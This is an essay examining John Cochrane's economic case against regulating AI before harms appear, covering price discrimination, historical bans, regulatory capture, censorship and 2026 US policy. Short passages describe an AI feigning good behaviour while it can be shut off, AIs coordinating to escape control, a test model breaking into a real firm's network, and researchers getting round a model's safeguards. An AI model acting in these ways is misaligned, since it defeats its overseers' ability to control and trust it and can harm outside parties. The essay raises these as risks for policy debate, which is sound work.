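# The Grumpy Economist: John Cochrane's case against AI regulation

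## The blog, its author and the economics behind it

*The Grumpy Economist* is a blog by John H. Cochrane, an American economist at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. It mostly covers inflation, central banks and financial markets. Since about 2024, Cochrane has also used the blog, along with essays, interviews and short videos, to argue that governments should not regulate artificial intelligence before anyone knows what harm it does. His case relies far more on general economics than on claims about how AI works, and much of it would apply to any new technology.

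### Cochrane and his blog

Cochrane made his name in finance, with research on stock and bond prices and a graduate textbook, *Asset Pricing*. His other main book, *The Fiscal Theory of the Price Level* (2023), argues that prices rise when people stop expecting the government to repay its debts out of future budget surpluses. *Biographical Sketch* (Cochrane, 2025) says that he studied physics at MIT, took his doctorate in economics at Berkeley and taught at the University of Chicago, from 1994 at its Booth School of Business, before moving to Hoover. He is a past president of the American Finance Association and an adjunct scholar of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. The sketch mentions no research on AI, and the nearest field in it is financial regulation.

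In *Gliding Through Life*, a Hoover Institution interview, Cochrane recalled becoming a libertarian while he was learning economics.

The blog's title came from John Cochrane's children, who called him the grumpy economist after one too many rants at the dinner table. He told this story in INOMICS's *Economics Blogging Tips From John H. Cochrane*, adding that he is not really grumpy. The posts go back to 2011, when he wrote on Google's Blogger service. He moved to Substack, a newsletter platform, in December 2023, according to his description of the blog in Reletter's directory entry, *The Grumpy Economist*.

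AI takes up a small part of the blog. A reader's index, Personal Learnings' *The Grumpy Economist*, summarises 21 posts from November 2025 to June 2026, and only one is mainly about AI. The rest cover topics such as Federal Reserve independence, tariffs, oil prices and Brazilian inflation. Hoover also films Cochrane for a *Grumpy Economist Weekly Rant*, which has a similar mix. In November 2026 he went from *Can We Afford the Welfare State?* to *Immaculate Disinflation* and then to AI.

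### His writing on AI

*I'm Ready to Be Automated*, an early piece that Chicago Booth published from a blog post, is about whether AI could replace Cochrane himself. It is undated, but he calls his 2023 book recent, which suggests he wrote it around 2024. He thinks he has about a thousand stories, almost none of them original, and that an interviewer's question works on him much as a prompt works on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If a bot could do 90 percent of his commentary, would the commentary business collapse?

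He answers with a supply-and-demand diagram. AI makes commentary cheaper to write, so the supply curve shifts down and to the right, the price falls and people consume more. Writers' total earnings are price times quantity, so they grow if demand is elastic enough that a 1 percent fall in price brings more than a 1 percent rise in quantity. Movable type did this for books. But he then partly takes this back, because his inbox is already overfull. Reading an article mostly takes time rather than money, and an AI writer does nothing to reduce that time. Demand may not grow much unless AI also sifts and summarises for readers. The piece is light, but he later applied the same reasoning to jobs in general, and his doubt about his own trade applies there too.

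Cochrane set out his position on regulation in "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax", an essay published in September 2024 in *The Digitalist Papers*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's collection on AI and American democracy. He argued for dealing with AI's harms as they appear instead of guessing at them beforehand. Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar and Hoover colleague, recommended the essay on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, but said he was somewhat more worried himself.

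In January 2026 Cochrane wrote "Are AI Stocks a Bubble?" The Hoover Institution's *A Bubble in AI Stocks?* (2026) summarises his answer as yes and no. Valuations are high, and earlier technology booms have often ended in lower returns. But railways and the internet also drew heavy investment long before anyone could tell which firms would win, so high prices alone do not show that investors are irrational. He added that stocks can behave a little like money. People hold cash although it pays no interest, because it is handy for buying things; traders may likewise accept a poor expected return on an AI stock because it is easy to trade on fresh news. He advised people who do not trade on news not to pay for that convenience, and not to bet against the bubble either.

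Cochrane followed with "Refine", a post on an AI tool for academic papers, in February 2026. In July he argued against the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) in a post titled "AI regulation" and an interview on a Cato Institute podcast. In that statement, economists and AI researchers called for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. The same lab had launched the collection containing "Just Relax" two years earlier. A video on AI and prices followed in November 2026.

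### How capable he thinks AI is

Yann Calvó López and Ben Golub developed Refine, a program that criticises drafts of academic papers. Cochrane (2026) writes in *Refine* that he ran the draft of an 80-page booklet on inflation through the program once, in free trial mode. He ranked its comments with the best he had received on any paper in his career, and put them in the top 5 percent of the referee reports (assessments that journals commission from other academics) he had read in 40 years.

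He printed several of the comments that impressed him. In the booklet, Cochrane claims that inflation took off in early 2021 because people learned that the US government would not repay a good part of its new borrowing. The program objected that he had little evidence of this belief apart from the inflation itself, which makes the argument nearly circular. It suggested checking dated events, such as votes in Congress or shifts in election odds, against expected inflation and bond prices. Cochrane accepted this. Another comment pointed to a tension between his claims that his theory and its main rival share the same equations and that recent events favour his. He had an answer, but admitted that he had spread it thinly through the text. The program also found algebra errors, including a sign error in the solution of a differential equation.

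In the earlier Chicago Booth essay, Cochrane had guessed that AI would struggle to replicate human creativity, though he admitted he might be deluding himself about his own originality. He called it astonishing when a program later produced a stronger version of a rival theory than the one he had refuted.

Cochrane's delight after one free trial is weak evidence about AI in general. Arnold Kling, also an economist and blogger, describes a rough check in *John Cochrane gets AI-pilled*. Using a $20-a-month plan, he asked Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, to referee the same booklet. The model could fetch only the first four chapters, but it raised the same problem of evidence, and Kling judged the comment about as good as Refine's. So the ability that struck Cochrane was probably not unique to one specialised product.

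Cochrane also used Claude to write a program that downloads data and draws a graph, and finished in five minutes rather than an hour. The code contained many commands he did not recognise. He wrote that making sure programs do what their users think they do "will be a new challenge".

In July he told the Cato Institute podcast that he was still a light user of AI because he was waiting to see which model turned out best, though in February he had promised to use Refine forever. He hoped that AI would be one of the defining technologies of its age, as the steam engine was in the 1830s and the internet in the 1990s. He was more skeptical of the 10 or 15 percent annual growth that some technologists expect, though he said "we should be so lucky" if it happened. US growth has stayed near 2 percent, at times 3 or 3.5, through the great inventions of the past.

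Cochrane's opposition to regulation therefore rests on the view that AI is a familiar kind of technology, one that makes people more productive, like the tractor and the loom, and not on a belief that AI is weak. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of what people do, including research, could accept all of his economics and still doubt that earlier technologies are a good guide to AI.

### The economic terms, and a test for regulation

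Economists usually favour free exchange by default, since two people who trade willingly both expect to gain. A *market failure* is a case where free exchange predictably gives a worse result than is attainable. One cause is monopoly. The only seller of a drug may limit supply to keep the price up, so that some patients go without even though they would have paid what the drug costs to make. Another common cause is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, as when a factory's smoke dirties the washing of neighbours who buy nothing from it.

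Governments fail in predictable ways too. *Public choice* is the branch of economics that studies how politicians and officials follow their own incentives. A legislator may keep a tariff on sugar because a few growers will remember it at the next election, while millions of shoppers will never notice. *Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, often by keeping competitors out. In Cochrane's example, bankers know more about their business than outsiders do, so they ask for rules, and the rules end up helping the banks. *Preemptive regulation* means rules that a government imposes on a technology before anyone has observed the harms they are meant to prevent. An example would be a law that bars the sale of any AI model until an official has judged it safe.

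On the podcast, Cochrane combined these ideas into a test that gives markets the benefit of the doubt. Anyone who wants a rule should document a market failure, show how the rule could fix it, and then think about how regulators have failed before and why this one would not repeat the failure.

Some rules can pass, such as a kind of bank regulation that Cochrane has long favoured. Banks borrow much of their money short-term, from depositors and others who can demand it back at once. Each lender who rushes to get out makes collapse more likely for the rest, which is an externality. In a June 2026 newspaper article that Personal Learnings summarises, he urged the new chair of the Federal Reserve to focus regulation on this short-term borrowing and worry less about how risky the banks' assets are.

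### The test applied to AI pricing

The Hoover Institution's video *Should AI Decide What You Pay?*, published on 17 November 2026, comes closest to a worked example on an AI question. Companies use customer data, and increasingly AI, to estimate what each buyer would pay and charge accordingly, which economists call price discrimination. Politicians have begun to ban it and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has threatened action, in Cochrane's view "before anyone understands the phenomenon".

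Cochrane imagines an ice cream shop owner who knows the most each customer will pay for a sundae: $7.53 for one, $5.22 for another and $2.73 for a third. Making one more sundae costs $2.72, the marginal cost. If these are the only customers and the owner must set a single price, $5.22 earns the most profit, but the third customer leaves without a sundae even though he would pay more than it costs to make. If the owner can charge each customer a different price, all three can buy one.

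| | Single price of $5.22 | Personal prices |
|---|---|---|
| Sundaes sold | 2 | 3 |
| Shop's income above marginal cost | $5.00 | $7.32 |
| Customers' gain (what they would have paid, less what they did pay) | $2.31 | $0 |
| Total gain | $7.31 | $7.32 |

Personal prices are efficient in the economist's sense, because the shop makes every sale worth making, as it would under perfect competition. The improvement here is a single cent, though it would grow with more customers in the gap between $2.72 and $5.22. Cochrane's other argument, about fixed costs, is stronger. If the shop needs $6 from these customers towards its rent, it closes at a single price and nobody gets ice cream, but personal prices keep it open. Software, drugs and airline seats have the same structure, with a huge cost at the start and almost none for each further unit.

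Cochrane grants that the arrangement seems massively unfair, since the shop takes the customers' whole gain. But he calls fairness a squishy concept and says that economic regulation has no chapter on it. Profits go back to shareholders, many of them ordinary people with pensions, so at worst personal pricing moves a little money from those with fewer stocks to those with more. He concedes that once a firm has covered its fixed costs, further discrimination brings more profit and no public benefit. He also concedes that much existing price discrimination is wasteful, because customers must spend time on coupons, loyalty schemes and forms to show that they will not pay the full price. He says this waste gives "a theoretical argument for regulation", but he doubts that regulators are competent to sort it out, and he thinks firms hold back anyway because customers hate the practice. AI might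 remove the waste, since it can personalise a price at almost no cost.

The theorem is sound, but it covers only a seller who knows each customer's limit exactly. A firm that sorts people into rough groups may sell more or less than it would at a single price, so efficiency can rise or fall. His trust in the firms' restraint also looks shaky. He cites the disappearance of haggling in shops and the greater ease of buying a car, but customers could see those practices. A price shown on one person's phone is much harder to compare with anyone else's. The test also doesn't address the objection that customers lose $2.31, because it measures the size of the total and not who gets it.

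Personal prices already exist, so economists can study them. For harms that have not yet happened, much depends on what Cochrane means by documenting a market failure. If he means evidence of actual damage, no preemptive regulation can pass his test. But economists can sometimes predict a market failure from incentives. Before any fraud occurs, for example, they can see that a company whose AI model helps swindlers would not bear the victims' losses.

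## Should regulation wait until harms are seen?

Cochrane's fullest case for waiting is "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax", one of 12 essays in *The Digitalist Papers*. Some references date the essay to 2023, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched the collection on 24 September 2024. A blog version seems to date from the same week, since the Managerial Econ blog recommended the piece on 26 September in *Fabulous essay on the history of trying to regulate technology* (2024) and credited the Grumpy Economist.

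Like Cochrane, Condoleezza Rice, the Hoover Institution's director, who led the project with three Stanford professors, took a relaxed view. In Hoover's account of the launch, she puts herself in the "run hard and fast" category while the technology is young.

Cochrane concludes that rules should follow observed harm. He gets there from four claims about history:

1. Nobody has ever foreseen the social and political effects of a major new technology.
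2. Societies that banned or delayed technologies out of vague fear have paid heavily for it.
3. Dangerous technologies, such as aircraft, became safe through experience, and there was always time to learn.
4. People who ask only about the dangers of AI lose sight of larger ones, such as war and pandemics.

Cochrane also argues that regulators end up serving big firms and that rules on AI's output amount to censorship, but those claims are about who regulates rather than when they should act.

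### Can anyone foresee what a technology will do?

Cochrane's best example is printing. Luther spread his pamphlets with movable type, and the Catholic Church censored what it regarded as misinformation. A century of religious war followed, but so did the scientific journal and the Enlightenment. A censor in 1520, worried about salvation, would not have considered any of these effects. Cochrane adds that even with hindsight, historians cannot agree on whether the industrial revolution helped or hindered democracy.

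This is hard to dispute as a claim about a technology's whole effect on society, but a regulator seldom needs to know the whole effect. In 1945 Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned that patients who took too little of it would breed resistant bacteria, and they did. That June, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, a group of scientists on the project warned the US government that using one on Japan would set off an arms race. They were right about the arms race, though they could not have described the world of 1990. Cochrane's history is therefore evidence against broad forecasts, such as that AI will ruin democracy, but much weaker evidence against narrow ones, such as that a model good at finding security holes will be useful to thieves.

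Cochrane uses the same claim against Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in economics a few weeks later. Acemoglu had written that disrupting complex social relations brings "all kinds of unforeseen consequences". He wanted to balance policies that favour innovation with "democratic input", and thought that leaving institutions to tech entrepreneurs risked "more destruction than we bargained for". In the conclusion, which The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, Cochrane accepts the point about complexity but argues that if nobody can foresee the consequences, the regulatory state cannot do anything about them. He also asks who Acemoglu's "we" is, and who would decide what balance is proper.

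The question about "we" is fair, since the passage names no agency or rule. The inference from unpredictability is weaker, because unpredictability mainly counts against detailed rules written for a guessed-at harm. A government that cannot predict what AI will do can still collect reports of accidents, pay for testing, or keep the power to withdraw a product, just as a householder who cannot foresee a fire can still buy a smoke alarm. *How I would regulate AI*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, grants that rules made before harms appear often miss, but still argues that governments should start thinking about how to make catastrophes less likely. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), a column in The Irish Times, goes further and argues that governments should certainly try to regulate AI, although they will probably fail.

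Cochrane argues that nobody has ever foreseen the outcome of a new technology, yet he ends with a prediction about AI: "It's going to be great." His best defence would be that new technologies have on the whole made people richer and healthier, so he can expect the same of AI without knowing how it will happen. That is reasonable, but if he can forecast from history, others can extrapolate from arms races or industrial accidents. The historical record is also biased, because no society can look back on a technology that destroyed it. A history of survival therefore looks the same whether the dangers were small or people were lucky.

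### What bans have cost

Cochrane's "classic story" of a harmful ban is the Chinese treasure fleet, whose huge ships sailed as far as Africa. He says the emperors banned ocean voyages in 1430 because they feared the power of merchants. The date is wrong, or at least misleading, because the fleet's seventh and last great voyage left Nanjing early in 1431 and returned in 1433. The fleet also belonged to the court, which used it to impress foreign rulers and collect tribute. Historians usually explain its end by its expense, the Mongol threat in the north, and rivalry between the eunuchs who ran it and other officials. The first Ming emperor did ban private overseas trade, but he did so in 1371. The fleet's end was therefore mostly a case of a government cancelling its own expensive programme.

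Genetically modified crops are a better example for Cochrane. European governments have kept most of them out of their fields, and scientific reviews have found the approved ones as safe to eat as ordinary crops. But he mistakenly writes that rice enriched with vitamin A "has saved the eyesight of millions". Farmers have hardly planted it. The Philippines approved it for cultivation in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. Correcting the mistake helps his case, since delay may have kept the rice from saving people's sight.

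Cochrane also overstates when he says the Bush administration banned research on new embryonic stem cell lines in 2001. The administration refused federal money for that research, but private and state money remained legal.

Cochrane says that regulators killed nuclear power in the 1970s over small doses of radiation, and he also lists it among the technologies whose dangers people dealt with as they emerged. Both could be true of different decades. But the US Congress set up a licensing system for private reactors in 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale commercial plant opened, and the industry grew under it for about 20 years. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also helped kill orders in the 1970s. Even so, nuclear power is probably his strongest case, because where utilities burned coal instead, they polluted the air and warmed the climate.

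Cochrane picked cases in which the fear looks excessive in hindsight. Cases in which caution worked are harder to notice, because the harm never happened. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence of safety. Nobody had yet linked it to birth defects. In countries that allowed it, about 10,000 children were born with malformed limbs and other damage. Drug approval also delays useful medicines, so one success does not settle the matter, but a fair count would have to include it.

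### Learning from crashes

Cochrane points out that a safety regulator in 1910 could not have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. But governments did start regulating aviation before it matured. In 1911, Britain let ministers keep aircraft away from places where they might endanger the public, and Connecticut began to license pilots. In 1919, an international convention required certificates of airworthiness and licensed crews for flights between member countries. Daily passenger flights between London and Paris began that year. The US federal government waited until 1926, when aviation companies themselves were asking for rules because crashes frightened customers away.

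These early laws were short, and officials added to them as they learned, which supports Cochrane's view of how good rules develop. But in aviation, experience led to a rule that no new type of airliner may carry passengers until an official body has certified the design. This closely resembles *preapproval* for AI, under which a company may release a model only after a government body has cleared it.

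People also die while governments wait to regulate, even when waiting works. The Adam Smith Institute's *We do rather love this debate over AI and regulation* makes the same argument as Cochrane, using the history of British motoring. Parliament extended the drink-driving laws for steam engines to cars only in 1925 and introduced driving tests in 1934. The institute, a free-market think tank, regards this as normal. By 1934 more than 7,000 people a year were dying on British roads. One can still think that the car was worth it and that stricter rules in 1900 would have done more harm than good, but any assessment of waiting should include these deaths.

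*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, gives a fuller account of what should happen during the wait. It proposes letting judges build up the law case by case, because forecasts are unreliable and early statutes are prone to regulatory capture. This approach works when a victim can sue and the defendant can pay damages.

### Larger dangers, and the Covid example

Cochrane calls the habit of asking only about AI "narrow-focus bias". He thinks that if people asked instead what threatens the economy, society and democracy, they would put a major war, civil unrest, a deadly pandemic, falling populations, environmental collapse and the end of growth ahead of "vague dangers of AI". This is sensible advice on where to direct attention, but it is incomplete as an argument against regulation, because a government can work on pandemics and AI in the same year and should judge each measure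 by how much good it does for its cost. The dangers also overlap, since AI could speed up a war or help someone design a pathogen. Ranking them also requires Cochrane to forecast what AI will do.

Cochrane's example of an overlooked danger is gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus to learn how it might become more infectious or deadly. He says the world has "almost certainly" just had its first pandemic from a human-engineered virus, and that this was the research "needing regulating". US intelligence agencies disagree over whether Covid came from a laboratory accident or from animals, but in 2023 almost all of them judged that the virus was not genetically engineered. A World Health Organization advisory group said in 2025 that the available evidence leaned towards animals, though it could not rule out a laboratory leak.

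If he is right about the origin, a rule to prevent the pandemic would have had to bind the laboratory beforehand. Some scientists had asked for such rules, and in 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments of this kind for three years. So by his own account, some experts foresaw a disaster, and a rule made in advance would have been right. Cochrane could answer that viruses had escaped from laboratories before, as SARS did in Beijing in 2004, so the harm was already visible on a small scale. That is a good answer, but it loosens his standard a great deal, because a small accident would then justify rules against a much larger one that nobody has seen.

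### When the first mistake is final

After an air crash, investigators work out the cause so that later aircraft can be made safer. Learning from accidents in this way only works if people survive the first mistake and can still correct it. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and nobody could apply the lesson after such a disaster.

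Some people worry that developers may build AI systems that outdo people at planning, persuasion and computer security. Because developers shape a system's goals through training instead of writing them out line by line, it may end up with aims that nobody intended. Such a system would have a reason to behave well for as long as people could switch it off, so a good early record would be poor evidence of what it would do later. Experience could therefore mislead as well as come too late. *AI pause regs look risky*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, criticizes strict AI rules but states the fear clearly. Legal liability and threats of retaliation restrain parties of comparable power, and some people think that AIs could become strong and coordinated enough to escape both.

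Cochrane says little about this objection. His essay is about society and democracy, and he puts AI's dangers low on his list without discussing whether people could recover from them. "There has always been time to learn" may be true of looms, cars and airliners, but the dispute is about whether it will be true of AI.

As an invented example, suppose a clumsy rule deprives society of 10 units of benefit and prevents only half of serious AI disasters. Suppose also that the chance of such a disaster without the rule is 5 percent. The expected damage from a disaster is its probability times the damage it would do.

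| | Damage of 100, which people can repair | Damage of 1,000, which is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5% × 100 = 5 | 5% × 1,000 = 50 |
| Act early | 10 + 2.5% × 100 = 12.5 | 10 + 2.5% × 1,000 = 35 |

Waiting is the better policy in the left column, and acting early is better in the right. In general, an early rule is worth having if the chance of disaster, multiplied by the share of disasters the rule prevents and by the damage a disaster would do, is greater than the cost of the rule. Nearly all of Cochrane's historical cases belong in the left column.

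He has good replies, and each changes one of these numbers. If the damage is put at a billion units, a 1 in 50 million chance of disaster is enough to justify the rule. That reasoning could justify almost any ban, even on something perfectly safe, so someone has to show that the probability is more than a guess. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, bgarfinkel points out that the people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He writes that it can be reasonable to put the chance of disaster at something like 10 percent on first hearing of such a risk. An estimate based on little knowledge should change a good deal as people learn more, and it may well fall.

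Early rules can also be hard to undo. If the rule in the example outlives its purpose and costs 30 instead of 10, the total for acting early is 55 even in the right-hand column, and waiting is better. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay against licensing the development of AI models, goes much further, arguing that the only sure way to prevent misuse of a model is to let almost nobody use it directly, and that the resulting imbalance of power could itself wreck society. The rule may also fail. The Noahpinion post says it is fairly likely that regulation would slow AI down and that harm would still come, in a form regulators had not expected. In the example, a rule that prevents only a tenth of disasters saves 5 units and costs 10.

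These replies show that a possible catastrophe does not justify every rule, but not that waiting is the safe default. They depend on estimates of probability, cost and effectiveness, and the claim that "nobody can foresee the outcome" provides no such estimates.

### A pause instead of a regulator

Someone could share all of Cochrane's distrust of regulators and still reject his conclusion, because an international pause on building more powerful AI would require less of officials than detailed rules do. Officials would have to detect very large training projects, but not judge whether a particular model was safe.

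A pause would be hard to enforce. *AI pause will likely backfire*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, doubts that countries could agree on a pause that worked. If they did, it argues, the global powers needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny, which is itself an existential risk. Hanson's blog adds that "pause" is a misleading word when nobody has reason to expect a solution soon. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines a disaster film that scares the United States into closing its AI companies while India, China and others carry on, so that the strictest country loses its influence over how anyone builds AI. *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a more modest "surgical pause", in which the leading company waits until the danger is close and then uses its lead over its rivals to do safety work.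 In theory this needs no government, but the company would have to give up its lead when it was most valuable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agree with Cochrane that AI is a normal technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic government intervention, and that the usual picture of superintelligence is incoherent. But they examine accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) one at a time, whereas Cochrane mentions dangers only vaguely. They also admit that they cannot be certain of their predictions, so they favour policies that would help even if they turned out to be wrong. The main one is to build resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks, which prepares for harm in advance without having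 to predict which harm will come. Cochrane also wants stronger institutions, but he expects most of the protection to come from competition, the courts, the press and universities.

### What counts as a harm that people have seen?

Cochrane's admirers have not agreed on how long regulators should wait. The Washington Post column *Regulators reflexively try to strangle disruptive tech. Now it's AI's turn* (2024) used the essay against Kamala Harris, then running for president, who had called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk". Chand Sooran, who writes a Substack newsletter, turned the argument into a principle he named Cochrane's Law. In *Bluebottles*, he wrote that governments should not regulate an innovation until they have some experience of it. His longer post, *Cochrane's Law*, required enough experience to understand the technology's "full impact". More than a billion people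 use AI, so the wait for some experience is already over. Waiting to understand its full impact would never end, since Cochrane himself says historians still argue about the impact of the steam engine.

Neither version covers how to respond to a near miss. In a hypothetical case, a company is testing a model's hacking skills on a practice network. A setup mistake lets the model reach a real firm's computers, and it breaks in, but engineers notice and shut it down before it damages anything.

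If only damage counts, nobody has seen a harm here and there is nothing to regulate. But aviation investigators study near misses as well as crashes, because the same fault may kill people next time. By that standard, the break-in would be evidence for narrow rules, such as requiring companies to keep tests like this one off the open internet and to report similar behaviour. It would not show that AI will permanently escape human control, and it would be a poor reason for a general ban. However, officials might never hear of the break-in unless a rule already required the company to tell them.

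## Can governments be trusted to regulate AI?

Cochrane's other two arguments, about capture and censorship, would hold even if everyone agreed on what harm AI does.

### Why he expects capture

In "Just Relax", which Chand Sooran quotes at length, Cochrane writes that scholars of regulation gave up the textbook account half a century ago. In that account, officials find a market failure and correct it. Cochrane thinks this explains almost none of the rules that governments write, partly because planners never have the information that prices convey. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and builders on another continent switch to plastic pipes without hearing of the flood. Officials who rationed copper would have to find out about the mine, the builders and the pipes. Similarly, no one in government can know what a new AI model would be worth to every clinic or repair shop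 that might use it, so officials easily underestimate what people would lose from a ban.

But prices leave out externalities, such as the losses of people swindled by AI users. Harvard economist Roland Fryer also starts from the premise that regulators lack knowledge in a March 2026 newspaper column, which aritang quotes in *WSJ Opinion*. He concludes that regulators should design rules that get companies to reveal information.

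Cochrane's argument about regulatory capture relies on George Stigler and James Buchanan, both Nobel laureates. Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, while Buchanan worked more on the incentives of politicians and voters. Airlines are the best example of capture. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares, and it admitted no new major carriers in 40 years. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, which the board did not regulate, often charged about half as much for similar trips. Congress deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978 and much of trucking in 1980.

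Telephones are a less clear example of regulatory capture, because regulators made AT&T, the national monopoly, connect its rivals' calls and equipment, and a government antitrust suit broke the company up in 1984. Capture also doesn't seem to be incurable, since Congress deregulated airlines and trucking even though most airlines, the trucking companies and their drivers' union opposed it.

### What airline deregulation left in place

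Cochrane writes that airline deregulation proved the old stories about safety wrong, but it could not have, because Congress left safety regulation in place. The Federal Aviation Administration went on certifying aircraft, licensing pilots and inspecting airlines, and the rate of fatal accidents kept falling. The 1978 law is good evidence that officials need not decide which airlines fly a route or what they charge, but it is no evidence about how safe flying would be without airworthiness certificates.

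A government that limited the number of AI companies or set their prices would be repeating the Civil Aeronautics Board's mistake. A safety test for models is closer to what the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does. But safety regulators can also be too close to the industry they regulate. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019.

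### What AI companies have lobbied for

On the Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane explained why AI companies might want rules. A firm that spends $100 billion on a model owns something with "a half-life of about six months and no profits". A rival can build on its ideas for far less, so the firm wants protection. He also suspects that talk of AI's enormous power helps attract investors. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* makes a similar charge, citing policy analyst Adam Thierer's observation that established AI firms often write the regulation themselves.

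The argument that large AI companies would use regulation to keep out competitors seemed right in 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. But in 2025 OpenAI, Google and Meta all pressed for federal policy that would override state AI laws. Anthropic instead endorsed California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law's strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it does little to keep start-ups out.

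The companies split in the same way over campaign money. AI companies and their boosters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, according to *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main funders of Leading the Future, a group that fights state AI rules. Meta funded its own groups with similar aims. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

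So most of the big firms spent money to avoid rules, which is evidence against the claim that incumbents want regulation to protect them from competitors. Cochrane could say that Anthropic fits his theory and that the others are capturing government by weakening it. But if lobbying for rules and lobbying against them both count as capture, the theory predicts very little. A more useful test of each proposed rule is whether a new company could afford to comply.

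### Chatbots and censorship

Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, quotes Cochrane's thesis that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy". Cochrane argues that a chatbot is a means of communication because it passes knowledge from some people to others, and that governments censor communication when they control it in advance. If models needed preapproval, he expects officials would begin by asking them who really won the 2020 election, or what happened at Tiananmen Square. Chinese regulators already test models' answers to political questions.

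American history gives Cochrane some support. In the 1910s several states set up boards that had to approve a film before anyone could show it. It took until 1965 for the Supreme Court to require such censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and face prompt review by a judge.

Cochrane's own, more recent example is *Murthy v. Missouri*, which he writes revealed how the Biden administration used threats of regulatory harassment to censor Facebook and X, often over claims about Covid that turned out to be right. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had brought the case. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, meaning they had not shown an injury that they could trace to the officials and that a court order would fix. The justices therefore never decided whether the officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Fortune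 (2024) quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's statement that the court could not reach the merits and Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, which describes months of "unrelenting pressure" on Facebook. Barrett also wrote that many of the trial judge's findings appeared to be clearly wrong.

Cochrane thus treats as established something the court left open. He does have other evidence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress two months after the ruling that senior officials had repeatedly pressed his company to remove Covid posts. The ruling may also worsen the problem Cochrane worries about. Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, argues that informal pressure is now hard to challenge unless the platforms themselves sue. An AI company that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has a strong reason not to sue.

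The case ended in a settlement in March 2026. The Trump administration agreed to a court order that bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and the cybersecurity agency CISA from coercing platforms to remove content, according to MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. Particle News reports that the order lasts ten years but protects only the plaintiffs' own posts on five platforms. It leaves the larger constitutional questions unresolved.

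Whether AI systems count as speech is also unsettled. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that chatbot output is speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway.

The strength of Cochrane's argument depends on what officials are allowed to test. They don't need to ask a model about vaccines to measure whether it can break into a computer network. But if they had the power to judge whether a model is "safe" in general, they could ask it about anything, including vaccines.

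### Washington's conduct in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says he had dropped an earlier draft hours before a planned signing in May, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the final text, directs the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they share it with outside partners. Section 3(c) states that the order does not create mandatory licensing.

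Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before letting any foreigner, including its own foreign staff in the United States, use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards and access their hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm calls the order's legal theory novel, because the department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

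Meanwhile OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and waited until July for permission to launch it broadly. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no company could regard such a request as voluntary. He imagines officials secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but was still keeping it secret in October, when Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal publication Lawfare.

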